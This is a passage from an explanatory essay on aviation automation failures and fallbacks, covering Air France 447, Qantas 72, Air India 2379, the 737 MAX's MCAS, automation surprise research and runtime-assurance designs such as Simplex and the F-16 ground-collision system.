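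However, the captain already had some feedback, because the autopilot turned the wheel in front of him. His attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator he was watching, also showed a growing right bank for most of the last minute, and he missed that too. Norman conceded that the information had been available in the cockpit and that nothing had drawn the crew's attention to it. In an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the second officer failed to notice the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. Another display would therefore not have been enough unless it got the captain's attention.

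In a later essay on automated cars, Norman recalled his argument differently, saying he had warned that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" because the people supervising it become complacent. This is closer to the NTSB's charge of over-reliance. The two explanations are compatible, since a controller that silently fixes every small problem gives its supervisors little reason to stay alert. The NTSB also thought the captain would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand. So automation did contribute to the problem, by removing a source of feedback that its designers failed to replace.

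Comair 3272 is better evidence for Norman's argument. No warning sounded when the bank exceeded the maximum the autopilot could command. The aircraft had a separate bank alert, but it was set to 50°, five degrees beyond the angle at which the autopilot disconnected. The manufacturer had originally chosen 40°, but the NTSB found that the FAA had insisted on 50° because it feared too many nuisance alarms during training. The manufacturer said it would be relatively simple to lower the threshold to 30° or 35° whenever the autopilot was on.

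If the bank steepened at a constant rate, an alert at 30° would have sounded about ten seconds before the disconnection, and one at 35° about six seconds before. The pilots would have had less time if the roll was speeding up. Even a few seconds might have helped, because in simulations the upset did not occur when pilots added power earlier or more evenly. But a bank alert would not have revealed the ice, which had been building since well before the turn.

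An alert for one known problem is easy to build. Norman said that any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive control-wheel compensation, but that nobody knew how to make automation notice and explain unusual trends in general without irritating the crew. Engineers have since built displays and controllers based on capacity for maneuver, which covers one broad class of these trends.

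Norman also suggested making automation either less or more intelligent. An autopilot that could use the rudder might well have coped with Flight 006's dead engine, since the rudder was powerful enough to balance the remaining three. But giving an autopilot more control has its own risks, and US rules require that an autopilot not cause hazardous deviations from the flight path even if it malfunctions, provided the pilot responds within a reasonable time. A more powerful autopilot would also need better feedback, because it could hide a larger problem for longer.

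## What happens when an autopilot gives control back in an emergency?

Comair's autopilot disconnected because the aircraft had banked past a fixed angle. On more recent airliners, the autopilot also disconnects when its sensors disagree and its computers can't determine which are right. The pilots then have to fly by hand with the same doubtful data. On some aircraft, the controls also lose safeguards at the same time.

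### Three probes and a vote

On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A330, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each control surface. The *Final Report* (2012) on the loss of Air France Flight 447, by France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), explains how the A330's computers choose among their sensors.

The A330 gets its airspeed from three Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Each probe feeds a separate channel. The flight-control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers drop both. They also check whether the speed they are using has fallen by more than 30 knots in one second.

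In BEA's example of an iced-up probe, an aircraft flying at 272 knots shows only 97. With that figure, the vote would go like this:

| Speeds still in the vote (knots) | Result |
|---|---|
| 272, 271, 270 | Use the median, 271 |
| 272, 271, 97 | Drop 97 and use the average, 271.5 |
| 272, 97 | Drop both |

Two probes might also ice up at the same moment, giving readings of 272, 97 and 97 knots. The median is then 97, so the only correct probe looks faulty. The separate check catches this because the speed in use has suddenly dropped by about 175 knots. But if both readings fell together by 20 knots a second, neither rule would catch it.

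Three probes protect well against a fault in one of them, but much less well against a cloud of ice crystals that all three fly through, just as NATS's backup could not help when a flight plan stopped both machines.

### What the controls lose

Control laws are the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Their most important difference is how they treat the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

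| Control law | Pulling the stick back | Defense against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor, or how many g the aircraft pulls | The computers limit the angle of attack |
| Alternate | Also commands a load factor | A warning only |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | A warning only |

In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick all the way back and the aircraft still won't stall. When the computers reject the airspeed data, they switch to a version of alternate law called alternate 2. Pulling the stick back still commands a load factor, but the computers no longer prevent a stall. Moving the stick sideways now moves the roll control surfaces directly.

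The autopilot has its own computers and its own test, which requires valid data from at least two of the three air data channels. If that test fails, the autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnect, and the engines stay at their last thrust setting until a pilot changes it.

### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. At about 2:00 UTC the captain left two copilots in the cockpit, with the one in the right seat flying. The A330 was at 35,000 feet in an area of large storm clouds. At about 2:08 the crew turned 12° left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar. Two minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes.

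| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic throttle disconnect |
| 2:10:16 | The copilot not flying says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns |
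| About 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft started to roll to the right. The pilot flying pulled the stick back and to the left. Over the next half minute he moved it from side to side, nearly to its limits, and raised the nose to 11°. The aircraft climbed through about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. In cruise at that height, the stall warning sounds only about 40 knots below normal speed.

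The other copilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. He lowered the nose to just above 6° and had the roll under control by 2:10:49. Two seconds later the stall warning came on, and he selected full power and pulled back again. In alternate law the computers still trim the aircraft automatically, and over the next minute the horizontal tail moved from 3° to 13° nose-up, where it stayed. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell.

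The sensor fault was much shorter than the stall. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The stall began sometime after 2:10:51 and was well established when the captain walked in, so it lasted between 2 minutes 46 seconds and 3 minutes 37 seconds. For nearly all of that time, ice was no longer affecting the speed readings.

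The pilots also still had good pitch and bank information, because the inertial units that supply it do not use the Pitot probes. BEA's list of causes therefore includes not only the ice but also the control inputs that destabilized the flight path and the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeeds with the right procedure or recognize the stall.

It is less clear why the pilot flying pulled back. In these conditions, a blocked probe also lowers the displayed altitude by 300 to 350 feet on two of the three channels, which might have prompted a small climb. BEA also noted that pilots learn to treat flying too fast as a serious danger, although modern airliners are much more tolerant of it. Neither explains why he kept pulling back through almost a minute of stall warnings.

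The original fault had also been foreseen, but the training for it was evidently not enough. Air France had put all three pilots through a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during its 2008–2009 training season, and the pilot flying had done his about four months before the accident.

### The stall warning that stopped

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. By then the angle of attack was above 40° and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

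The A330 treats its angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. The vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to work properly, and the rule prevents false alarms when they don't have it. But Flight 447 was falling so steeply that its measured speeds dropped below the limit.

The warning was silent in the deepest part of the stall. At about 2:12:17, the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was what he needed to do to get out of it. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

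The stall warning's silence could easily have confused the pilots, but it can't be the main explanation for the accident. They had already heard the warning for most of a minute without recovering, and it stopped only after the aircraft had stalled. The BEA found no valid angle of attack below 35° after that point.

### Qantas 72

Eight months before Flight 447's computers rejected bad data and gave up control, the computers on another A330, Qantas Flight 72, made the opposite mistake by accepting bad data and acting on it.

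On October 7, 2008, a flight from Singapore to Perth was at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, for every flight parameter. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. The event injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

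FlightGlobal reported that the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt at the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

The autopilot was on when the unit failed, but the command came from the flight-control computers, which sit between the stick and the control surfaces even when a pilot is flying by hand. Switching off the autopilot would not have bypassed them. A safeguard against stalling became the hazard because the computers received false data indicating that the wing was close to a stall.

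The computers had a filter for false angle-of-attack readings. It was generally very effective but could not handle multiple spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart, according to an ATSB finding quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*.

A simplified filter shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the true angle is 2° and a spike of 50° arrives. The filter rejects it and holds the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Then it has to use the sensor again, because an aircraft can't fly for long on an old reading. If another spike arrives at exactly that moment, the filter lets it through. Holding the old value for longer would only change when a spike could get through, and would delay the computers' response to a real change in angle. The median of 2°, 2° and 50° is 2°, so a plain median would have excluded the bad unit's reading, but the A330 did not process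 angle of attack that way.

This was the only known case of the flaw causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, yet the same flight pitched down twice within three minutes. It was rare for a unit to fail by producing repeated spikes, but once one had, two spikes were much more likely to occur with the timing that could cause a pitch-down.

The pilots returned the aircraft to level flight. They made an urgency call, raised it to a mayday when they learned how badly people were hurt, and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. They landed about an hour later, according to a summary of ATSB's *Aviation Occurrence Investigation AO-2008-070 Final, A333 In-flight upset*. They limited the harm after each pitch-down but had no chance to prevent the first.

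Airbus redesigned the algorithm, which made the computers more tolerant of the fault. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reported that the investigators never found out what had set off the spikes.

Together, the two A330 accidents show why a stricter filter is not a complete solution. Rejecting more data causes more disconnections, some of them unnecessary, while accepting more sometimes lets the automation act on a false reading. Designers can reduce both problems with better sensors or better ways of comparing their readings, but with a given set of sensors they have to choose a balance.

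### Air India 2379

On August 4, 2026, an Air India Airbus A320neo lost all three hydraulic systems, which power the flight controls, at 36,000 feet between Phuket and Delhi. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) released a preliminary report on September 4.

On an Air India Phuket-Delhi flight, the first of three hydraulic systems lost pressure at 9:32 a.m. Indian time, and the other two followed four seconds later. Business Today's *Air India Phuket Delhi flight lost all three hydraulic systems* reports that the autopilot disconnected almost at once and a continuous chime began. Three seconds later, a stall warning sounded for about two seconds. The aircraft rose 372 feet above its assigned altitude and then dropped to 292 feet below it. The seat-belt signs were off, and 24 people were hurt, four of them seriously.

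The first officer was flying, and the captain later took over. For about four seconds, neither pilot could use the elevators or ailerons, according to an Airbus analysis described in a Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026). The hydraulic systems began to recover about nine seconds after the first one failed, though the exact timing is still uncertain. In Airbus's analysis, as reported in The New Indian Express' *AI's Phuket-Delhi flight lost controls for four seconds after multiple hydraulic failures* (2026), all three systems failed within two seconds and recovered within seven.

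This is an extreme case of an autopilot giving control back, because for a few seconds the pilots could hardly control the aircraft. They can't take credit for restoring the hydraulics in that time, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing to hold the aircraft level while the main controls weren't working.

The AAIB did not explain the loss of pressure. The aircraft had been flying with a known defect related to its power transfer unit, which can use one hydraulic system to pressurize another. The airline had deferred the repair a week earlier, as the rules allow, and the AAIB has not said whether the defect contributed. The captain's drug test came back "non-negative", but the AAIB has not linked that to the upset.

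One pilot complained in Hindustan Times' *Hydraulics fail in seconds, no route diversion* that the report also leaves out the crew's stick inputs and the cockpit voice recording. Without them, it is impossible to tell how much of the climb and drop came from the failure and how much from the crew's response when the controls came back. Another pilot told the newspaper that Airbus does not train crews for a triple hydraulic failure because nobody had contemplated one. He spoke anonymously, so this is weak evidence about Airbus's reasoning.

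### The 737's vertical guidance

The FAA's September 2026 inquiry into the Boeing 737 concerned a much smaller loss. VNAV, the vertical navigation function that flies the aircraft to planned altitudes along its route, can drop out after a go-around, when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away to try again.

CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that VNAV may disengage if the crew flies a precision approach on autopilot, goes around and then changes the programmed flight plan, leaving a simpler form of automatic pitch control. Boeing says the autopilot keeps working and that all pilots train to land without VNAV.

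The problem is mostly timing, because the aircraft is low and close to an airport, and its crew is already busy. "How busy do you want your crew to be?" one airline source asked CBS News.

An airline first told Boeing about the fault in November 2024. Boeing decided in February 2025 that it was not a safety issue, then opened a formal review in 2026 after operators supplied more information. It had planned a software fix for 2028 but is trying to deliver it sooner. The FAA held back certification of the 737 MAX 10 during its own review, according to AVweb's *FAA Delays 737 MAX 10 Certification Over Software Issue*.

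The review ended quickly, and on October 5 Ryan reported in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (2026) that the FAA saw no safety concern because pilots remain in control. Tabnak's *وقتی یک خط کد، بوئینگ را دوباره به دردسر انداخت* (2026), an Iranian news report, adds that the FAA considered the cockpit indications clear, and that an FAA bulletin of October 3 extended the warning to older 737s with the same software but did not make a fix mandatory.

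The FAA's decision seems reasonable on this evidence because the crew loses one function, can see that it has gone, and still has an autopilot. But "pilots remain in control" would be a poor general test of safety, since Flight 447's pilots were also in control in the sense that the aircraft responded to the stick.

### What the crew gets back

In the three Airbus cases, the crew had to handle an aircraft in an unusual condition while lacking good information. The severity of that condition varied a lot. Flight 447 was rolling a little in light turbulence when the autopilot disconnected, and the crew's own inputs caused most of the later trouble. Qantas 72 and Air India 2379 had violent upsets that began with a technical failure.

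The information problems also differed. The Air France pilots lost their airspeed displays, while one of the air data units on the Qantas flight was producing false values that could look real. Pilots know not to use a value that is missing, but they may have to compare several instruments to find one that is false.

Alarms add to the crew's work. When an A330's autopilot disconnects, the crew hears a loud warning and sees a red message. If the thrust locks, a chime also sounds every five seconds until someone deals with it. On Flight 447, two short stall warnings also sounded, and the copilot not flying spent several seconds reading system messages aloud in a disorganized way. None of those messages was false, but together they gave the pilots no simple instruction such as "keep the nose where it was".

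Even the guidance on the main display could be unhelpful. The A330's flight director displays crossbars that show a pilot where to steer. The bars disappear when the measured airspeeds differ and return automatically when two match again. By then the aircraft may be climbing or descending in a way nobody intended. The manual's instructions were to switch the flight director off if pilots were not following it, but Flight 447's crew left it on.

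Flight 447's copilots had only 46 seconds to sort out the problem between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning starting. The captain came back 51 seconds after the warning began. By comparison, the process operators Bainbridge described liked to spend 15 to 30 minutes in the control room before taking over a plant.

Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the brittleness problem* that crew and automation now form a single brittle system, which performs very well in known situations but may fail catastrophically in ones that are hard to understand. He gives two possible reasons. Pilots may lose knowledge and flexibility through long exposure to reliable aircraft and strict procedures, or the aircraft may have become harder to understand. Flight 447 fits the first explanation fairly well, since the pilots had trained for the initial fault and still did not apply the procedure.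 It is too early to say which explanation fits Air India 2379.

### Most disconnections end safely

These cases are a biased sample because investigators write long reports about disconnections that hurt people, while a crew that loses the autopilot, flies by hand for a minute and switches it back on may leave little more than a maintenance entry. Even the fault that started Flight 447's emergency is usually brief. According to the BEA, experience with ice crystals in very severe conditions showed that a probe typically recovers within one or two minutes.

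Mohrmann puts the worldwide rate in 2019 at 1.13 accidents per million flights, about 60 percent lower than in 2001. This doesn't reveal how often autopilots disconnect unexpectedly, but it does limit how dangerous the average disconnection can be. If $a$ is the number of accidents per flight and $h$ is the number of flights with an unexpected disconnection, as a share of all flights, then the chance that such a flight ends in an accident is at most:

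$$\frac{a}{h}$$

If the autopilot disconnected unexpectedly on one flight in 1,000, at most about one in 900 of those flights could have ended in an accident. If it disconnected on one in 10,000, the limit would be about one in 90. Both frequencies are assumptions, and the true risk must be well below either limit because many accidents have nothing to do with the autopilot.

So we can't conclude from Flight 447 that pilots usually fail when an autopilot disconnects. But a low average risk is weak evidence about the hardest cases, just as the dispatch firm's average didn't show what happened at levels 9 and 10. Most disconnections may happen in calm air with every instrument working. To find out how well crews cope in worse conditions, airlines would have to count disconnections with bad sensor data or an upset aircraft separately, including those that ended without harm.

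## Which surprises overturn what people believed about a system?

Flight 447's crew had trained for the fault that started their emergency, but most Boeing 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the function that contributed to two crashes of that aircraft in 2018 and 2019.

Safety researchers distinguish fundamental surprises, which show people's beliefs about a system to be wrong, from situational surprises, which are unexpected but fit those beliefs. The distinction comes from Zvi Lanir, who wrote about failures of national intelligence. Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, applied it to a hospital computer failure, using four tests from Lanir:

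| Question | Situational | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Does the event fit existing beliefs? | Yes | No |
| Could people have said what to watch for? | Yes | No |
| Would a warning have prevented it? | Yes | The warning would itself have been the surprise |
| What does learning take? | New data, which seems easy | A new model, which is hard |

The third row is the strangest. Suppose a caretaker finds the building cold one morning because the boiler has broken. He knew boilers break, and a day's notice would have let him call a plumber. Now suppose the boiler has been broken for years and the heat was coming through the wall from a bakery, which has just closed. Notice that the bakery would close on Friday would have meant nothing to him unless he also learned that he was wrong about where the heat came from.

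### The hospital that could not restart its computers

A failed network component shut down almost all computing at a large academic medical center for 67 hours. Staff canceled 52 major procedures and diverted at least 70 ambulances. The direct cost was close to $4 million. As far as Wears and Webb knew, no patients were harmed.

The hospital had lost all its computers once before, 13 years earlier, so staff saw the outage as a familiar kind of trouble. But when they replaced the failed component, the system would not start. An abandoned project to make the computers more reliable had left behind modules that nobody knew about, which blocked the restart. After technicians found and fixed a second, unrelated hardware fault, they discovered that the same project had also changed the permissions on the start-up files, and nobody in the IT department could correct them.

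The broken component was a situational surprise, but the permissions were a fundamental one, because the IT staff had believed they understood their system and that only sabotage could compromise their control of it.

The rest of the hospital improvised well. Staff tracked patients with armbands reserved for mass-casualty incidents, and finance workers, who could not send bills, carried orders and results around by hand. A review afterward produced 104 lessons, mostly local and technical. The IT department learned more broadly that its knowledge of its own system was incomplete and that it should expect more surprises, but this lesson hardly spread beyond the department.

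Wears and Webb give several reasons. The hardware explanation came first and was easy to understand, while the full one took about 36 hours to emerge. Because the improvisation had worked, a deeper inquiry seemed less urgent. Senior leaders were also busy with a new records system, which looked like a clean replacement for the old one.

It may not matter that the clinicians missed the broader lesson, since they need to be ready for an outage whatever causes it. The lesson was more useful to the senior leaders, who were about to let another vendor install software.

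### One sensor and four seconds

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that changed how the 737 MAX handled at high angles of attack. When the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. It could not compare readings and reject an outlier, as the A330's computers do with airspeed, so one falsely high reading was enough to activate it.

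Much of what is known about its development comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report severely criticizes Boeing and the FAA, but it draws heavily on Boeing's own emails and presentations.

A false reading could make MCAS push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. They had to turn off two cutout switches to end the cycle. An alert was supposed to warn crews when the two sensors gave conflicting readings, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

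Boeing relied on pilots to counter a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance expected them to recognize a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without their command, and react within four seconds. In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". A stabilizer moving at a steady rate would travel more than 2.5 times as far in that time as in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. In 2016 it redesigned MCAS to give it more authority, and did not repeat several of its earlier tests.

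Boeing also judged that repeated false activations were no worse than a single one. That is true only if the pilot completely undoes each of them. If the pilot reverses only four-fifths of each movement, five activations will leave the stabilizer where one unopposed activation would have put it. A Boeing employee wrote in a June 2016 email that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but dismissed the matter as not a safety issue.

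Pilots had no chance to raise the question themselves, because in March 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was that pilots would not need simulator training to fly it.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times.

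### A known failure with a known checklist

Eight days later, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack data. Its stated purpose was to emphasize the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer. It described the 10-second movements and the five-second pauses but did not mention MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the unfamiliar name might have confused pilots, who needed to recognize a runaway stabilizer, not troubleshoot MCAS.

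This argument was reasonable but incomplete. A pilot in an emergency needs to know what to do more than why the problem is happening, and the checklist included the right action, since the cutout switches stop MCAS just as they stop other stabilizer runaways.

But the pilot first has to see that the checklist applies. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the cues from a bad sensor differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis. Boeing's bulletin listed nine possible indications, including disagreements in speed and altitude and the alert that did not work on most of the fleet.

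Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many of them had asked for information. On November 27, its officials met the union that represents American Airlines pilots. One official argued that the procedure was the same whatever had caused the runaway. A union representative replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The official saw the surprise as a new cause of a known failure, but the union representative thought it showed that pilots had misunderstood how their aircraft worked. In January 2019, Boeing proposed MCAS training that consisted only of reading.

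On December 3, 2018, the FAA quantified the risk of another such accident. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the company had told the pilots' union might take about six weeks.

Anyone could have roughly estimated the chance of a second fatal crash without knowing what MCAS was. The MAX had been in service for about 17 months before its first. At that rate, the chance of another within the next 132 days was about 22 percent. One crash is very little evidence, so the 95 percent interval runs from under 1 percent to about 61 percent. The growing fleet would have raised the estimate, and the warnings to pilots should have lowered it.

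Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed 132 days after Flight 610, killing 157 people. By then the FAA had named the hazard and tried to calculate its risk, so it almost certainly thought a second MCAS crash was possible. Yet it did not begin its first detailed review of MCAS until January, after the risk assessment, and had not finished when Flight 302 crashed.

### Surprising to whom?

The first crash was a different kind of surprise for different people, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's evidence shows:

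| Group | What they knew before Flight 610 | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers who raised concerns in 2016 | False sensor data could trigger MCAS, and pilots might struggle if it kept activating | Situational |
| The MAX's chief project engineer | A runaway stabilizer could be catastrophic without pilot action, but not how slowly the test pilot had reacted | Partly fundamental |
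| The FAA | An MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, but not how MCAS worked in full | Partly fundamental |
| Most MAX pilots | Nothing about MCAS | Fundamental |

The classifications are a matter of judgment, particularly the middle two, but they show why there is no single answer to whether the crash was a fundamental surprise. A fundamental surprise for one group can result from another group's failure to communicate. Telling the pilots about MCAS, for example, required no new discovery about aerodynamics.

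SCSC's *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, a talk abstract, describes another such accident, in which neither training nor documentation would have prepared the crew for what the automation did.

### "What is it doing now?"

Most surprises in the cockpit are much smaller. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) analyzed questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots, who described the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" The original analysis, *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts), estimated that this happens to a pilot about three times a year.

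In 90 percent of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. In a clear example of a situational surprise, one respondent described an aircraft that turned back toward the start of an approach because the crew had reprogrammed it. The pilot wrote that the reason was clear, but "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". Of the 180 pilots who described an event, 59 percent said it had not changed their trust in the automation.

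De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare two explanations. One is that pilots trust automation too much, and the other is that they have gaps in their understanding of complex systems. They concluded that the data favored the second, but the evidence on causes is weaker than they suggest. The most common cause pilots gave, for 63 percent of events, was "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a misunderstanding by the pilot, because certified aircraft systems rarely break. But they did not check any of the events, so some of the systems may have malfunctioned.

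The percentages also seem to have different bases. The paper says that 38 pilots' answers, or 12 percent, named too much trust. That is 12 percent of the 315 reasons pilots gave, but 21 percent of the 180 events. The figure for lack of knowledge is 19 percent. If that is a share of events, as the 63 percent must be, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When the survey asked about automation surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher than too much trust, 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

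The survey is also limited as evidence about fundamental surprise because pilots could not report surprises they never noticed. In 89 percent of cases, they said they had noticed the problem themselves. A MAX pilot in 2017 could have answered the questionnaire honestly without giving any hint that something was missing from the manual.

### Kind or degree?

Rarity does not separate the two kinds of surprise. Suppose a hospital's IT manager is 99 percent sure that her staff can restart their system (belief $A$) and gives a 1 percent chance to some undocumented change that would stop them (belief $B$). Bayes' rule says how an event $e$ should change the odds:

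$$\frac{P(B \mid e)}{P(A \mid e)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(e \mid B)}{P(e \mid A)}$$

If a network component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing tonight under both $A$ and $B$, its failure leaves the odds between them unchanged. But if a failed restart after the repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance under $A$ and a 1 in 2 chance under $B$, seeing one raises the probability of $B$ from 1 percent to about 83 percent. On this account, surprises differ in degree, according to how far they move someone from one belief to another.

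The calculation works only if the manager had already thought of $B$. If she had not, she has no 1 percent to multiply and must come up with the explanation before she can weigh it. This is the best argument for a difference in kind. It fits the hospital's permissions problem better than it fits Boeing, where some engineers had already described the danger.

The tests can give different answers for the same event. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Bar (2025) classifies the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as a situational surprise for Israel because its intelligence services were already watching Egypt and Syria closely. Yet Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, also says that they held a preconception that ruled out an attack. The surprise was therefore situational by the test of what to watch for, but it looks fundamental by the test of existing beliefs. Asking Lanir's questions separately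 is more useful than arguing over the label.

Hindsight is a harder problem, because ignored emails are easy to find after an accident, but nobody can list the fundamental surprises to come. The distinction is more useful in the days after a first failure, when investigators can ask which beliefs the event contradicts, and whether the people who must respond to the next failure understand the system as its designers do. American Airlines pilots were asking this in November 2018, more than three months before the second crash.

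Designers can also write down the beliefs that a system's safety depends on and look for evidence against them. Almost six years before Flight 610, for example, a Boeing test pilot gave the company reason to doubt that pilots would react to MCAS in time.

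## Can automated systems fall back safely?

A fallback is the mode, procedure or person that takes over when automation cannot continue. Boeing's fallback for MCAS was the pilots, whom it expected to step in within four seconds if the system went wrong. Fallbacks are attractive because one response can deal with many faults, so designers don't have to foresee them all. But a fallback has to work in the conditions that made it necessary, and Boeing's own test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to step in.

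### Stopping, carrying on and doing less

A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when it breaks. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe bursts or the train splits in two. NATS's flight-plan software failed safe in this sense in 2023, when it shut down to avoid passing on wrong data.

A fail-operational system keeps doing its whole job after a fault. An airliner that lands automatically in thick fog needs such a system, because its pilots may not see the runway until the last few seconds. Two or more autopilot channels fly the approach together, and if one fails, the rest complete the landing.

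A system that degrades gracefully is designed to lose function in steps instead of failing completely. The Airbus A330's flight control laws work this way. When the computers on Air France Flight 447 rejected its airspeed data, they stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, but the pilots could still steer it.

The right fallback depends mostly on whether the system can reach a harmless state. A train can usually stop where it is, while an airliner 100 feet above the runway can't. Fail-operational designs keep a system working for a while after a fault, but a second fault may leave it with no backup, so they need another fallback. As Flight 447 showed, a reduction in automation that seems small to an engineer can be hard for the crew to handle.

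### The Simplex architecture

The controller that performs best is often too complicated to prove safe. A simpler one may be slower or less efficient, but engineers can verify it. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an architecture called Simplex to get the benefits of both. The complex controller runs the system until a monitor predicts that the system is about to leave the region where the simple controller can still recover it. The simple controller then takes over.

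In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The 777 could benefit from the new software as long as the plane stayed within the conditions in which the old laws would keep it stable.

Let $x$ be the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and let $S$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can recover without breaking a safety limit. The monitor checks every $T$ seconds and leaves the complex controller in charge only if:

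$$\text{Reach}_T(x) \subseteq S$$

Here $\text{Reach}_T(x)$ is the set of states the system could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller does. For many linear systems, engineers can calculate $S$ as an ellipsoid, $x^\top P x \le 1$. They choose the matrix $P$ so that $x^\top P x$ shrinks whenever the simple controller is running, which keeps a system that starts inside the ellipsoid from leaving it.

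Suppose a driverless car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward a parked truck. Its simple controller can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared, and its complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared. The monitor checks every half second whether to switch to the simple controller. By the next check, the car could have covered 10.25 meters and reached 21 meters per second, and braking from that speed takes another 44.1 meters. The monitor must therefore switch if the gap is less than 54.35 meters. If it switches just below that distance, the car stops about 14 meters short of the truck.

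The calculation relies on only one property of the complex controller, its maximum acceleration. So the car would still stop in time even if the controller were full of bugs or were a neural network that nobody understands.

But the guarantee depends on other assumptions. If the road is wet and the brakes work half as well, the same switch comes too late, and the car hits the truck at about 11 meters per second, or 25 miles per hour. The monitor also needs an accurate measurement of the gap. On Qantas 72, false data led a safeguard to pitch the plane down. The complex software must not be able to crash or block the simple controller, and the two controllers must not share a flaw, as NATS's main system and backup did.

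Engineers can allow for wet roads by assuming weaker braking, but the monitor will then intervene earlier and more often. If it intervenes too often, the system loses most of the benefit of its complex controller, and users may want to switch the monitor off.

### A fallback that saves pilots

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began using in 2014, applies much the same rule, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The system continually compares the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to touch the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

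The automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter jets is set to act very late, after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Its designers put doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that kept interrupting them.

In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived toward the ground while his instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student survived. By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than 10 pilots.

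These saves are better evidence than a long record without accidents, because each one began with an aircraft that was about to hit the ground. Someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered anyway, but that is easy if the pilot was unconscious. The total number of saves isn't a success rate, however, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

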